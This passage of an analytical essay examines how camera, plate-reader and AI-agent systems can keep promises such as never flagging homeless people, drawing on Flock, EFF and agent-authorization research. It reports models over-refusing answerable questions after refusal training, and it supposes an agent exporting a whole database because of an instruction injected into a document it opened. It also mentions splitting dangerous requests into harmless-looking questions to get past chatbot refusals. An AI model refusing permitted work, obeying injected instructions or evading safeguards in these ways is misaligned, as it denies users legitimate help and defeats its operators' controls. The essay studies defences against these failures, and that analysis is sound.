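Training can change this, but the effect depends on the examples. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of one model on the same 546 questions, 147 of which had only clues to the answer. For those 147, one copy was trained to reply that the video could not settle the matter, and the other to give a guess with its reason. In the test, the copy trained to refuse rejected 92% of clue-only questions, but it also refused 15.7% of answerable ones, up from 2.7%. The copy trained to guess made suitable guesses on 40.4% of clue-only questions, up from 1.6%,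 without refusing more answerable ones. An operator that trains its system only to refuse in doubtful cases may therefore lose permitted flags even where the footage settles the matter.

### Asking

A model that notices the deciding fact is missing can ask someone for it. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, tested this with 223 pairs of tasks from a benchmark for AI agents. Both tasks in a pair contain the same request at the same point, such as to place a stock order, but one lacks a detail or tool the agent needs. The agent should act on the complete task and hold back on the other, so an agent that always acts or never acts scores 50%.

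The best of seven models, GPT-5.4, acted on 83.4% of the complete tasks and held back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones, for a score of 80.7%. Gemma 4 31B acted on 97.8% of the complete tasks but held back on only 59.2% of the incomplete ones. These agents had an easier job than the doorway system because they could see when an order was incomplete, such as when it named no stock.

The benchmark's official score does not measure whether the agent asked. When Liu and Han told GPT-5.4 not to ask, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points in three task categories, but its decisions did not improve. Telling Gemma to ask before guessing improved its decisions by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of four categories. A developer who trained or chose a model by that score would tend to get one that guesses.

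Models tend to settle on one plausible reading of an unclear question even when the prompt tells them to request more information, according to *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), which describes an entry in a language-processing competition.

Other models ask too often. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models 50 synthetic medical cases, showing each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more item or pass the case to a doctor. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 asked in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence. It still asked in 50% when it had all the evidence and nothing was left to request.

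Asking did not reliably lead Qwen to more correct diagnoses. It made a diagnosis in 68% of 105 cases after receiving the item it had chosen, compared with 57% after receiving a random item, and even that difference was statistically inconclusive. A truthful answer about where the man lives would settle the doorway case, while a symptom usually only adds evidence about a disease. But in this experiment the requested item was always available in the medical record. A camera system that asks where the man lives gets no reply unless the operator has arranged for someone to find out.

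## Can a user, a credential or a trusted record supply the missing context?

An operator can let the system get the deciding fact from outside the footage. The system can ask the person concerned, check a credential, look up a record, or delay the decision until somebody finds out. Any of these could work, since a rule that consulted the missing policy got all of Xiao's matched pairs right. But the system then has to trust the source of the new fact, and it usually has nothing else in its input to check that fact against.

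### Stated reasons

Illinois bars out-of-state police from searching its license-plate data to investigate immigration offenses, abortion or gender-affirming care, as the ACLU explains in an article on search logs. A photograph of a car doesn't show why an officer is searching for it, so Flock asks the officer for the reason. Until late 2025, officers usually typed their answer into a text box that accepted anything.

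Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) describes the company's filters, which check whether the reason typed into that box concerns immigration enforcement or reproductive care. If it does, the software excludes every camera network that has the filter switched on from the search. Flock applies the filter automatically in states with clear laws against such searches, and police administrators elsewhere can switch it on.

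Flock argues that the filters make compliance easier. They run on every search without extra training or paperwork, and the company can update them when a state changes its law. They are probably most useful with officers who intend to obey the rules. A detective in Texas may not know what Illinois prohibits, but if she types her real reason for the search, the filter applies Illinois law.

The filter does not stop an officer who types a different reason. US Senator Wyden of Oregon announced in July 2025 that Flock would extend the filters to his state. In an October letter to the company, he called them "meaningless" and recommended that communities remove the cameras (Wyden, 2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had given his office data on six months of nationwide searches, 11.4 million in total. In more than 14% of them, officers gave only the word "investigation"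 as the reason, with no case number.

A filter on immigration and abortion would let these roughly 1.6 million searches through. If one officer is looking for a stolen car and another for an immigrant, and both type "investigation", the filter cannot distinguish the two searches.

Most of the searches in the 14% may have been ordinary police work, so the figure does not measure abuse. It also understates how many searches had uninformative reasons, because it covers only one word. *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026), an analysis for EFF, describes a search that a Goshen police officer ran on May 7, 2025, giving the reason "idk", short for "I don't know". The search covered 6,474 networks with data from 82,413 cameras. Other officers typed "LMAO", "lol" or random letters, according to TechSpot's summary of the analysis, *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches*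 (2026). In Spokane County, Washington, RANGE Media found the reasons "xxxx", "law" and "dice".

Entries such as "LMAO" are better evidence of indifference than of concealment, because an officer with something to hide would be unlikely to draw attention to the search that way. The box accepted jokes as well as real explanations, so officers had little reason to take it seriously.

Others were vague on purpose. A website called HaveIBeenFlocked had published police search records, including license plates and the reasons for the searches. In December 2025, a Houston-area police intelligence center responded with a safety bulletin, Houston HIDTA's *Law Enforcement Flock Information Published* (2025). It told officers to be "as vague as permissible" to keep sensitive information out of public records, 404 Media reported in *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*. It gave "Investigation"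 as an example of a suitable reason, according to van Pelt's *FBI Circulates Bulletin*, published on HaveIBeenFlocked. The bulletin also suggested, without evidence, that people might use the site to retaliate against police. An FBI division in Atlanta forwarded the bulletin to the bureau's wider intelligence community.

This advice makes the reason field less informative even if every officer who follows it is honest. A vague reason is evidence of an improper search only if officers give vague reasons more often for improper searches than for proper ones. Once officers type "investigation" to protect their cases, a reader can learn almost nothing from the word about which searches were improper.

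Officers also have an incentive to avoid certain words. The best-known improper search came to light because a Texas officer typed "had an abortion, search for female" before searching more than 83,000 cameras, a figure that EFF reported. The ACLU points out that nobody would have heard of the case if the officer had left out the word "abortion". It also quotes a text message from an officer on a joint task force with federal agents. He wrote that he had lost his access to Flock because someone using a colleague's account might have typed "immigration" and drawn "undue attention" to it.

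After the Texas case, Flock audited its searches and said it had found no credible case of police using the system to find women seeking healthcare. As the ACLU notes, such an audit can find only the searches that officers labeled with that purpose. In Spokane County, for example, where the sheriff's policy prohibits using the cameras for traffic enforcement, two deputies were easy to identify because they had typed "traffic infraction" and "TRAFFIC".

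### From a text box to a menu

Flock has since changed the form. In December 2025, Thomas's *Offense Type Dropdown* announced that officers would have to choose at least one offense from a menu before every search. The menu uses standard categories from the FBI's crime-reporting system. Typing a reason became optional unless the officer chose "Other". In September 2026, Flock told Senator Josh Hawley, who was investigating the company, that the menu replaced the text box because typed reasons had not always been specific enough, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026).

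A menu makes "idk" harder to enter, though many officers choose "Other", according to TechSpot's summary of the EFF analysis. A menu can also make a lie easier to prove. "Investigation" is true of almost any police search, so nobody could prove that an officer who typed it had lied. An officer who chooses a stolen-vehicle offense while looking for an immigrant has made a false statement. A missing theft report could expose the lie, but the software still cannot detect it at the time of the search.

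Langley (2026), Flock's chief executive, announced two further changes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. A city can now choose the offenses for which other agencies may search its cameras. It could allow searches for stolen vehicles, missing people and violent crime but block those related to immigration enforcement. By the end of 2026, every police search will also need a case code. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but an administrator will have to review the search.

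The first change gives cities more control over the rule, but the rule still applies to whatever offense the officer selects. A case code is more promising because it points to a record outside the search form. The ACLU doubts it will help much. Officers can invent a number or enter the wrong one, and an outsider can't interpret a number without the case file. Langley did not say whether Flock would compare the codes with police departments' own records.

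EFF argues in *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), its reply to the August announcement, that police should need a warrant from a judge to search historical data about a specific vehicle. A judge cannot observe an officer's motives either, but unlike a menu, she can ask for evidence of the purpose before the search and refuse if there is none.

Reasons typed into a chatbot are even weaker evidence. An officer who lies to Flock at least risks losing their job, but an anonymous burglar risks very little by telling a chatbot "I'm locked out of my own house."

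### Verified credentials

A credential improves on a stated reason because someone other than the user vouches for the credential. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes using credentials for questions whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why. The paper's example is "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system.

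The model's provider would first work with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, then decide what proof a user must supply for each. In biology, basic knowledge might require no proof, gene-editing protocols might require an identity check, and the question about surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the matching credential. If not, the system can refuse and tell the user which credential to obtain. In borderline cases, it could answer but keep a more detailed log.

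The design divides the work sensibly, since the classifier judges only the content of the answer, which it can see, and the credential establishes a fact about the user that no text could prove. Wybitul's proposal also makes it harder to use the common trick of splitting a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, each of which a chatbot would answer. The system refuses doubtful questions by default, so a user needs a certificate to get them answered, however they are worded.

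The burden on other users may be modest. Wybitul estimates that even crudely demanding verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check costs less than $2 per user. A provider could also start by offering verification only where it would otherwise refuse, which would give legitimate users another option without taking anything away. But the paper was a proposal, and nobody had tested its methods for sorting answers into these risk categories. Wybitul also acknowledges that linking names to questions creates a surveillance risk, and that some legitimate researchers live in countries where they cannot get the certificates.

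A credential does not reveal what its holder wants. Suppose 1,000 people ask the protein question and 10 of them mean harm. One of those 10 holds a biosafety certificate, as do 600 of the other 990. If the system answers only certificate holders, the chance that a given answer helps someone dangerous falls from 1% to about 0.17%. Answering everyone does more good than harm only if one harmful use does less than 99 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. Answering only certificate holders raises that limit to 600 times. However, 390 legitimate users would get no answer, and a provider that had promised never to help anyone dangerous would still break its promise once.

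Police officers have about as strong a credential as a plate search could require, and some have misused it. The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days* counts nearly 50 documented cases of officers misusing the network. In one case, a Milwaukee officer resigned after allegedly tracking his romantic partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months, according to Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. Each of those searches could have come from a valid account. The victims found out by looking up their own plates on HaveIBeenFlocked, the site the Houston bulletin warned about.

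Sometimes a login does not establish who is searching. Wyden's letter says that in several cases local police shared their Flock passwords with federal agents, who used them for immigration searches, and that in others local officers ran the searches themselves at the agents' request. A fingerprint check would have stopped the first practice but not the second, because the officer running the search was the authorized user.

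### Trusted policies and records

When a restriction depends on whether someone has permission, the organization that grants the permission can record it. The system then needs only access to the record and a way to apply it, without relying on anyone's account of the facts. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes software that does this for AI agents.

A company may give an agent permission to read, export, create and delete records because its employees sometimes need each of these. But suppose an employee asks only to see this period's records and a summary of anything unusual. The agent could still export the whole database, perhaps because a document it opened contains an instruction to do so, and the company's permissions would not prevent it.

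Zhu and Wang place a gateway between the agent and the company's data. The gateway derives a short-lived certificate from the employee's authenticated message. Here, the certificate would cover reading and summarizing the current period's records. The gateway hides the export tool from the agent, then compares each action the agent proposes with the certificate and the company's standing permissions. Text in attachments and web pages cannot add anything to the certificate. If the employee asks the agent to delete record 123, a proposal to delete record 124 fails the check.

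The certificate can only narrow what the company already allows, so even one that misreads the request cannot give the agent a permission that the company withheld. It could still allow more than the employee asked for. In 306 trials with language models, the agents completed no unsafe action, but the gateway accepted unsafe proposals at rates of 9% to 27%, always as drafts that it did not carry out. A correction eliminated those too, but substantially reduced the amount of useful work completed. Zhu and Wang conclude that the main remaining problem is the certificates' precision.

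The method also assumes that the company's permissions are correct and that the employee's message is honest. Zhu and Wang define "intent" as the request the user expressed, and they explicitly exclude the user's unobservable state of mind. Their gateway can establish that an export goes beyond what the employee asked for. If the employee asks for an export in order to sell the data, the gateway can compare the request with the company's rules, but it cannot observe the plan to sell.

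In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that no check can close this gap, because there is nothing definite to check against. They separate two questions that software companies often combine under the word "verified": whether an action follows the rules, such as staying within a budget, and whether it does what the user wanted. The system can test the first before a payment, and anyone can confirm it afterwards from the amount. The second has no equivalent test afterwards, because the answer is in the user's mind. Later feedback is only a rough guide to it, since a user may be happy with a result they didn't ask for.

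Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of intent. Their example of misleading language is the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026 for purchases by AI agents. The standard uses cryptography to fix the amount, the merchant and the time window. They consider the engineering sound but worry that the name will lead people to think it also proves what the buyer wanted.

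Their argument is about whether an agent has understood its user, while a restriction on purpose usually concerns what the user means to do next. The same difficulty applies here, though perhaps less strongly, because a trusted record can rule out many false purposes even though it cannot confirm the true one. Suppose an officer says she is looking for a stolen car. A system that checked theft reports before each search would stop her if she were using theft as a pretext for following a former partner whose car had not been reported stolen. If the car had been reported stolen, the system would allow the search but could not determine whether she also had a private interest in the car.

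Such a check becomes harder when the record belongs to somebody else. Bhatia and Neuman consider an agent that passes its numerical estimate of a user's intent to another company's agent. The estimate is easy to send, but the conversation behind it stays with the first company, and sending that too could expose private information. They argue that an estimate sent alone is worse than none if the recipient trusts it, because it looks like a checked fact. Police departments already have this problem. Wyden reports that 75% of Flock's police customers have joined a tool that lets every other member search their cameras. The town that owns a camera may receive an offense category from a department several states away, but not the case file that would support it.

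Flock has widened that gap in one respect. It told customers in a December 2025 email that, to protect investigations and officers, the audit records a camera's owner receives would include the offense type but no longer the typed reason (Flock Safety, 2025).

### Deferral

If none of these sources has the fact yet, the system can withhold its decision until one does. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) includes this option in a specification for software that supervises AI agents. The software always forbids some actions, such as deleting a company's main database. It allows or blocks others based on context, meaning what the user asked for and what the agent has already done. When that context is missing or contradictory, the software defers the action until it has more information. In Errico's example, an agent starts to replace a system's passwords outside the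 usual maintenance hours. This could be legitimate or an attack, so the software waits for further checks or a human decision.

The value of a deferral depends on the answer it returns. Suppose that, for the 1,000 identical alerts, each deferral always returns the truth but takes time and trouble equivalent to a loss of *c*. The operator then flags only the permitted class and gains 0.7*b* − *c* per case on average. Without deferral, it gains 0.7*b* − 0.3*L* by flagging everyone or nothing by flagging nobody. Deferral is therefore worthwhile if *c* is less than both 0.7*b* and 0.3*L*. If waking a homeless man is twice as bad as a useful alert is good (*L* = 2*b*), the operator should defer whenever *c* is below 0.6*b*.

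Now suppose the answer comes from a guard in a back office who watches the same video. Monday and Tuesday look the same to her too. If she interprets the footage no better than the software, her review is worth nothing, so the operator should not pay even a small *c* for it.

A human reviewer may still notice a cue that the software missed, but like a larger model, she can't extract more from the footage than it contains. She may also know something that is not in the footage. For example, a guard who has worked in the building for ten years might remember the resident's coat and recognize him by it, while a guard hired last week would have only the video.

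Langley writes that a Flock alert is "a lead, not a conclusion", and that an officer has to confirm the plate by eye before stopping a car. This is a good safeguard against misread characters, because the officer can see the correct ones on the car. It does not help when the important fact is not on the plate. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, a Florida woman described spending 13 days in jail after a Flock camera detected her car near a fatal crash, TechSpot reported. The authorities were looking for a similar vehicle. Checking the plate again could have confirmed that the car was hers, but not whether it had been in the crash.

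Reviewers also get tired. Errico notes that agents can carry out hundreds of actions a minute, and that people who must approve them tend to become overloaded and approve by habit. Bhatia and Neuman argue more generally that a system that stops too often for confirmation seems safe but trains its users to click "yes".

Waiting can also do harm. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, a user asks an agent to secure a rental apartment. The agent pays a holding deposit, and then the letting agency's software demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process. The user loses the deposit and the application without getting to decide whether the apartment was worth the intrusion. Deferring to the user in time would have been better than refusing, because only the user knew the answer.

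### The four sources in the doorway

In the doorway example, suppose the operator tries each source in turn on the year's 1,000 sleepers. The figures are invented, but they show that the sources fail in different ways.

The operator could install an intercom that asks each sleeper, "Do you have somewhere to live?", and suppress the alert if the answer is no. Suppose 240 of the 300 homeless people say no. The other 60 stay silent or claim to have a home, out of embarrassment or fear of what the question is for. Of the 700 others, 140 say no because they have worked out that this answer keeps the guard away. The answers then identify homeless people exactly as well as the backpack did, but they are easier to fake.

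The electronic key is a credential, so the operator could flag only sleepers whose key identifies them as residents. If 50 residents try their keys before lying down, the system flags those 50 and gives up the other 650 permitted flags, since tourists, neighbors and residents who have lost their keys have no key to try. It also flags a man the landlord evicted last week, because nobody has canceled his key.

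The operator might use a trusted record, such as a list of homeless people from a local outreach group. The system would then need face recognition to tell which entry, if any, matches the person in the doorway, and face recognition does not work well on a man whose face is to the wall. Suppose the list covers 250 of the 300 and the system recognizes 200 of those. It suppresses alerts about those 200, but also about 10 people who have found housing since the group wrote the list.

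Finally, the operator could defer every case to an outreach worker who talks to the sleeper in person. Suppose she learns the truth in nine out of ten cases in each class, and the operator sends no alert in the rest.

| Policy | Flags | Violations | Lost permitted flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Ask over the intercom | 620 | 60 | 140 |
| Flag only holders of a resident's key | 51 | 1 | 650 |
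| Check faces against the outreach list | 790 | 100 | 10 |
| Send an outreach worker | 630 | 0 | 70 |
| Send the video to a guard in the back office | As for the software alone | As for the software alone | As for the software alone |

The outreach worker does best because only she collects the deciding fact that night, from someone who knows it, with time to judge whether he is telling the truth. But she has to make almost three visits a night, all year. The key comes closest to "never" among the automatic methods, but an operator that wants to know who is in its doorway is unlikely to buy a camera system that produces only 51 alerts.

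The new sources of information help only under the outcome reading. An operator that has promised to keep housing status out of its decisions cannot ask about it, look it up or send someone to find out. Flagging only proven residents has the same flaw, because it uses proof of a home as the reason for an alert.

Even on the outcome reading, the operator has to be careful about whom it sends. A message asking an outreach worker to check on a sleeper is itself a flag. She may be kinder than a guard, but she still wakes him at two in the morning. If the promise should allow her visit, the operator has to write that into it.

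## Can the commitment be rewritten in terms the system can observe?

An operator that cannot obtain the deciding fact can rewrite the promise without it, replacing "homeless" with a condition visible in the footage, such as a posture, an object or an act. The camera system can then apply the rule on both nights in the doorway without knowing where either man lives.

The exemption based on cues also used visible conditions, but only as evidence of whether someone was homeless. The promise still concerned housing, so wrongly guessing that a homeless man had a home broke it. If the promise is rewritten to concern only the visible condition, a mistake about someone's housing no longer breaks it. Whether the change helps homeless people depends on how often they meet the new condition.

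Suppose the new rule allows an alert only when some visible condition holds. Let α be the share of the 300 homeless sleepers who meet it, and β the share of the 700 others. The rule produces 300α alerts that violate the original promise and blocks 700(1 − β) alerts that the promise permitted. The share of alerts that violate the promise falls below 30% only if homeless sleepers meet the condition less often than the others (α < β).

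### Four new promises for the doorway

The operator could rewrite its promise in at least four ways. The figures are invented, like the others in this example, and count violations of the original promise under the outcome reading.

| New promise | Alerts left | Violations | Lost permitted flags | Outcome reading | Process reading | Capability reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag sitting, lying, sleeping or tents | 0 | 0 | 700 | Kept for these alerts | Broken if the condition is a stand-in | Broken by the tent detector |
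| Flag only listed acts, such as forcing a door | 100 | 10 | 610 | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Never send these alerts to the police | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | Broken | Depends on why the operator chose them | Kept |
| Do not offer loitering detection | 0 | 0 | 700 | Kept for these alerts | Kept | Kept, unless another function can replace it |

**Never flag sitting, lying, sleeping or tents.** This rule requires software that can recognize postures and tents. It would eliminate all 1,000 alerts, because they all came from people who lay down. But the cameras may still have a rule about people standing near the door, and a homeless man sheltering there from the rain would trigger it.

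The 700 lost flags may include the most valuable ones. A man who has collapsed in the doorway looks much like a man asleep there, and the rule suppresses alerts for both. It would also suppress an alert for a homeless man with hypothermia.

To spare tents, the software also has to detect them, and somebody could use the detector to target tents instead, as with the exemption score. If the operator chose tents because homeless people live in them, the rule also uses a stand-in, since it detects tents rather than homelessness.

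The system could **flag only acts on a short list**, such as forcing a door or breaking a window. If 100 of the 1,000 sleepers also do one of these things, and 10 of those 100 are homeless, violations fall from 300 to 10. The operator keeps 90 permitted flags and loses the other 610.

If every permitted flag has the same value, the list is worse than suppressing alerts about people with backpacks, which left 560 permitted flags and 60 violations. This holds whenever violations are weighted lightly enough for either rule to be worth running. But the flags probably differ in value. If an alert about a forced door is worth 20 times as much as an alert about someone asleep, the list keeps about 75% of the value of the permitted flags and removes 97% of the violations. Unlike the backpack rule, it also satisfies the process reading.

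The result depends heavily on which acts are on the list. Urinating in public is as visible as forcing a door, but people without a toilet are more likely to do it. Suppose 100 of the homeless sleepers and 40 of the others urinate near the entrance, and none of them does anything else on the list. Adding urination to the list brings the total to 240 alerts, 110 of them about homeless people. The violation share is then 46%, higher than under the two-minute rule.

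The operator also has to describe each act without relying on another fact the system cannot observe. "Breaking in", for example, depends on whether the person has a right to enter. A resident who pries at his own jammed door makes the same movements as a burglar, so the rule should refer to prying at the door. The operator should then expect some alerts about residents.

Flock sells a sound detector that works from a list of this kind. *How Flock's Audio Detection Works, and the Concerns We Hear Most*, by Flock's chief product officer (Quintrell, 2026), lists gunshots, fireworks, car crashes and sideshows (street gatherings where drivers perform stunts). The device compares about five seconds of sound at a time with the listed events. It discards the audio unless something matches, in which case it saves a short clip, estimates the location and sends an alert.

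Putting an observable event on the list removes the need to guess who somebody is, but the system can still misidentify the event. Software listening for gunshots can mistake a firework for a gun. According to EFF, gunshot detection in Chicago led police to shoot at children who were lighting fireworks.

The commitment could be rewritten as a rule never to send these alerts to the police. The software can follow this rule because its own records contain each alert's type and recipient. The building's guards would still receive all 1,000 alerts, so the operator would lose no permitted flags but would also avoid no violations. The rule helps only if the public cares mainly about police contact.

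Even then, the rule controls only the software. If the guards phone the police about one alert in ten, without knowing who has a home, about 30 of the 100 calls will be about homeless people. Officers could also request the stored footage, as in San José's pilot.

**Do not offer loitering detection.** The system can follow this version without detecting anything. This version gives up all 700 permitted flags, just as never raising an alert would, but the operator no longer has to trust a threshold or a posture detector.

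Its weakness is that a general search tool can replace the missing function. Flock's FreeForm searches camera footage for a person or vehicle that the user describes in ordinary words, and it can send an alert when a match appears, according to Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*. WIRED reporters reconstructed part of the police interface from its code and found a watch list that monitors an area until someone fitting a description, such as "person wearing scrubs", appears (TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*). If such a tool accepts "person lying in a doorway", the customer has loitering detection again, even without a product of that name.

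### What a filter on wording catches

A company that offers such a search can restrict the words that users type. The query is part of the input, so software can check it before searching any footage.

*Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, 2026) describes the filter on FreeForm. Searches for racial slurs, sexual innuendo, and people's names return no results. A search that might affect First Amendment rights, such as freedom of religion or assembly, triggers a warning. If the officer continues, the search goes to a superior for review. Thomas also writes that searches for "Star of David" or "Japanese flag" should return nothing, so it is unclear which searches the filter blocks and which only trigger a warning.

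In Dunwoody, Georgia, a Flock employee demonstrated the filter with two searches. It blocked "Star of David" and allowed "Cowboy hat". It was sensible to include a non-religious phrase, because a filter that blocked everything would pass a test with religious terms alone. But both phrases are easy to classify, since one names a religious symbol and the other describes a hat that people of any religion might wear.

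Harder cases describe a group in neutral words. A search for "man in a long black coat and black hat" names no religion, but near some synagogues on a Saturday it would return mostly Orthodox Jewish men. In the doorway example, the operator might block "homeless", "vagrant" and "tent", but a user could search instead for a sleeper with a large backpack, worn shoes and several coats. Using the invented figures from earlier, that search would return 160 of the 1,000 sleepers, 154 of them homeless.

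Blocking more words would not fix this, because ordinary investigations need the same words. Police have used FreeForm at least hundreds of times to search for people with descriptions such as "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. A witness to a robbery may remember only a coat and a backpack. If a filter rejected every description that could pick out a group, it would reject much of what witnesses tell the police.

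Some of the recorded searches did name a group. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026) quotes one for a "white woman wearing grey shirt" that also described her hair color, shorts and shoes. Flock denies that anyone can search by race, and TechRadar reports that the software blocks some terms related to race, ethnicity and religion. The officer may have typed the search before the block existed, or the filter may have missed it because "white" also describes shirts and cars. A log of what officers type may also include searches that returned nothing.

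Filters can also make the opposite mistake. A detective might search for a Star of David because a witness saw one on a robber's necklace. Another officer might search for the same symbol to find Jewish people near a protest, and the filter would receive identical text from both.

### Searches for Romani people

The clearest evidence about wording comes from license plate searches, not from FreeForm. EFF analyzed the reasons officers typed for these searches between June 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 80 agencies had used terms for Romani people, an ethnic group with a long history of persecution, in hundreds of searches. The terms included "roma" and a common slur, and officers often mentioned no crime. The searches covered the systems of thousands of departments, none of which appears to have objected.

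A filter on the reason field could have caught the slur, and it might have been most useful for officers who used the word without thinking. Several departments told EFF that they would address the problem, but their replies were mostly about language. Sacramento police reminded staff to be careful about how they record their reasons, and a representative of the Irvine, California, police suggested that officers "use a case number or use a different term".

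Changing the reason entered for a search does not change the search itself. The sheriff's office in Lake County, Illinois, searched 14,467 plate readers for a dark pickup truck and entered a slur and the word "scam" as the reason. It could have run the same search with a case number instead. That might be acceptable if the officers had a good lead on a particular truck, but if they suspected the driver because of ethnicity, the case number would only hide their reason.

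Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, used the slur six times with a feature called Convoy, which finds vehicles that travel together. EFF considers this a way to target a whole traveling community. Convoy works without an ethnic term, so a filter on wording would not prevent this kind of targeting.

Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, ran more than 150 of the searches and defended them, saying detectives had to use the exact terms attached to case files from other agencies. This is a problem for a word filter, but it doesn't explain why a case file should classify a burglary by ethnicity.

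EFF also had trouble classifying the entries by their wording. It removed one agency from its list after learning that the search term was a person's name. It left out most searches for "Romanian", and those for "traveler" without an ethnic description, though it thinks many of them were relevant. A filter would have to classify the same entries without being able to ask the department about them.

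### Removing a function or promising not to use it

Withdrawing a function avoids these wording problems. In October 2025, EFF drew attention to a Flock pilot that used the company's gunshot microphones to detect human distress, including screaming, and warned that it could send armed police to every loud interaction on a street. Whether police should respond would have depended on whether someone was in danger, which a scream alone often does not show.

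Flock announced on July 10, 2026 that it was removing the feature, as Smalley reported in *Flock Safety kills acoustic system designed to detect 'human distress'*. Quintrell writes that only a small number of customers ever had it. Flock no longer has to distinguish a victim's scream from a reveler's, but it gave up a possible way to learn of violent incidents in places where its other tools worked less well.

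But the microphones remain, and they still analyze sound continuously. Flock had added distress detection to equipment that cities had bought to detect gunshots, and EFF warns that companies and police can find new uses for installed devices without asking the public. Quintrell acknowledges that worry and cites the removal as evidence of restraint. It is some evidence, but the company acted after public criticism and could reverse the decision.

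Dallas police have made a weaker commitment. The department is replacing its cameras with Verkada models that come with facial recognition, and about 431 were running when the Dallas Observer published *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won’t use facial recognition*. Sergeant Adam Reinhart told the Observer that the department does not use the feature, and said "we don't plan on using it". He said activating it would require a vote of the full city council and an audit would easily show the change.

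Nick Hudson of the ACLU of Texas objected that, without a binding public commitment, the department could switch the feature on at any time. The council vote would be an obstacle if the city enforced it. But it would be easier for Dallas to activate a function its cameras already have than for Flock to restore one it had removed.

The promise is also narrower than it may sound. Leaving the cameras' own facial recognition off would not by itself stop an investigator from submitting a frame of their footage to other software. Dallas police planned in 2024 to use separate facial recognition software on still images and recorded video, with a supervisor approving each request (Axios' *Dallas Police Department to try facial recognition software* (2024)). After the rollout, police reported in a memo that 94 approved requests had produced leads in 34 cases, according to Dallas Observer's *Dallas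 Police Ramping Up Use of Facial Recognition Tech for Case Solving*. Officers can also search the new cameras' footage by clothing, gender, and items such as a backpack.

Houlton, a small town in Maine, went further than Flock or Dallas. It ended its agreement for Verkada's technology in February 2026 as part of a settlement with residents, who were concerned that the technology violated the state's strict facial recognition law.

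In the doorway example, the operator could likewise buy cameras with loitering detection and leave the detection switched off. As long as nobody changes the setting, the cameras produce no loitering alerts and the operator keeps the promise on the outcome reading. The operator could also turn the detection on in an emergency, such as a search for a missing child. This does not satisfy a promise to offer no such function, because the cameras have the function from the first day.

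### Is it still the same promise?

A rewritten promise may no longer be the one the public was given. People who heard "we never flag homeless people" did not agree to ten alerts a year, let alone 300 that go to a guard instead of the police. An operator could rewrite the rule until its software passed and still advertise the old version.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology made a related complaint about Flock's people searches, calling them "a classic bait-and-switch" because towns had expected a tool for finding stolen cars and missing children. Flock had told the public for years that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals", but it has built a tool that searches for people and vehicles by how they move, which it says is still in testing (The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*). Flock can truthfully say that its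 plate readers do not support FreeForm searches for people, but a resident who sees a Flock camera on a pole may not know whether it is a plate reader.

The best reply is that people can check the narrower promise. Two strangers who watch a clip can usually agree on whether someone pried at a door, but neither can tell from the clip whether he has a home. Outsiders can also examine a filter if they can get its records. The *Reports* page of Have I Been Flocked? lists a public report on the decisions Flock's filter makes about FreeForm searches. A reader could compare those decisions with the company's published rules and look for neutral descriptions that the filter allowed.

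Even these records can leave the purpose unclear. The same website found that an account called "Flock Intelligence" had searched Dunwoody's cameras 606 times in five months, and that many of the searches were about political expression (Have I Been Flocked?'s *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*). Thomas explains that Flock tests its filter by searching for sensitive terms, and that Dunwoody had given permission for testing. A test and a real attempt to find protesters could leave the same words in the log.

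The reply justifies replacing a promise that nobody can verify, but an operator that switches to a list of acts should do so openly, by publishing the list, withdrawing the old wording and explaining what has changed. In the doorway example, it would have to tell the public that it will send an alert about anyone who pries at the door, including a homeless man.

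## How can an operator audit a commitment when violations look like permitted acts?

An operator that keeps its original promise, "we never flag homeless people", will eventually have to show that it has done so. Suppose it gives an auditor everything the system received and produced in a year: 1,000 clips of people lying in the doorway, each with its alert. She can watch every clip and still not know whether the alerts include 300 violations or none, because she, like the system, cannot tell from the footage who was homeless.

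To count violations, she needs the deciding fact from somewhere else, such as an interview or a shelter's records. She can test the other two readings of the promise without it:

| Reading | What the auditor does | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Finds out the housing status of people in a random sample of alerts | Interviews or outside records |
| Process | Changes one cue in otherwise identical footage and compares the alerts | Test footage, and the operator's reasons for choosing the rule |
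| Capability | Checks which functions the software offers and who can switch them on | Product documents and a log of settings |

### Sampling the alerts

The auditor can draw a random sample of alerts and establish the housing status of only those people, instead of interviewing all 1,000 sleepers. If 30% of the alerts concern homeless people, a sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one, so she can usually disprove a claim that alerts never concern homeless people within days.

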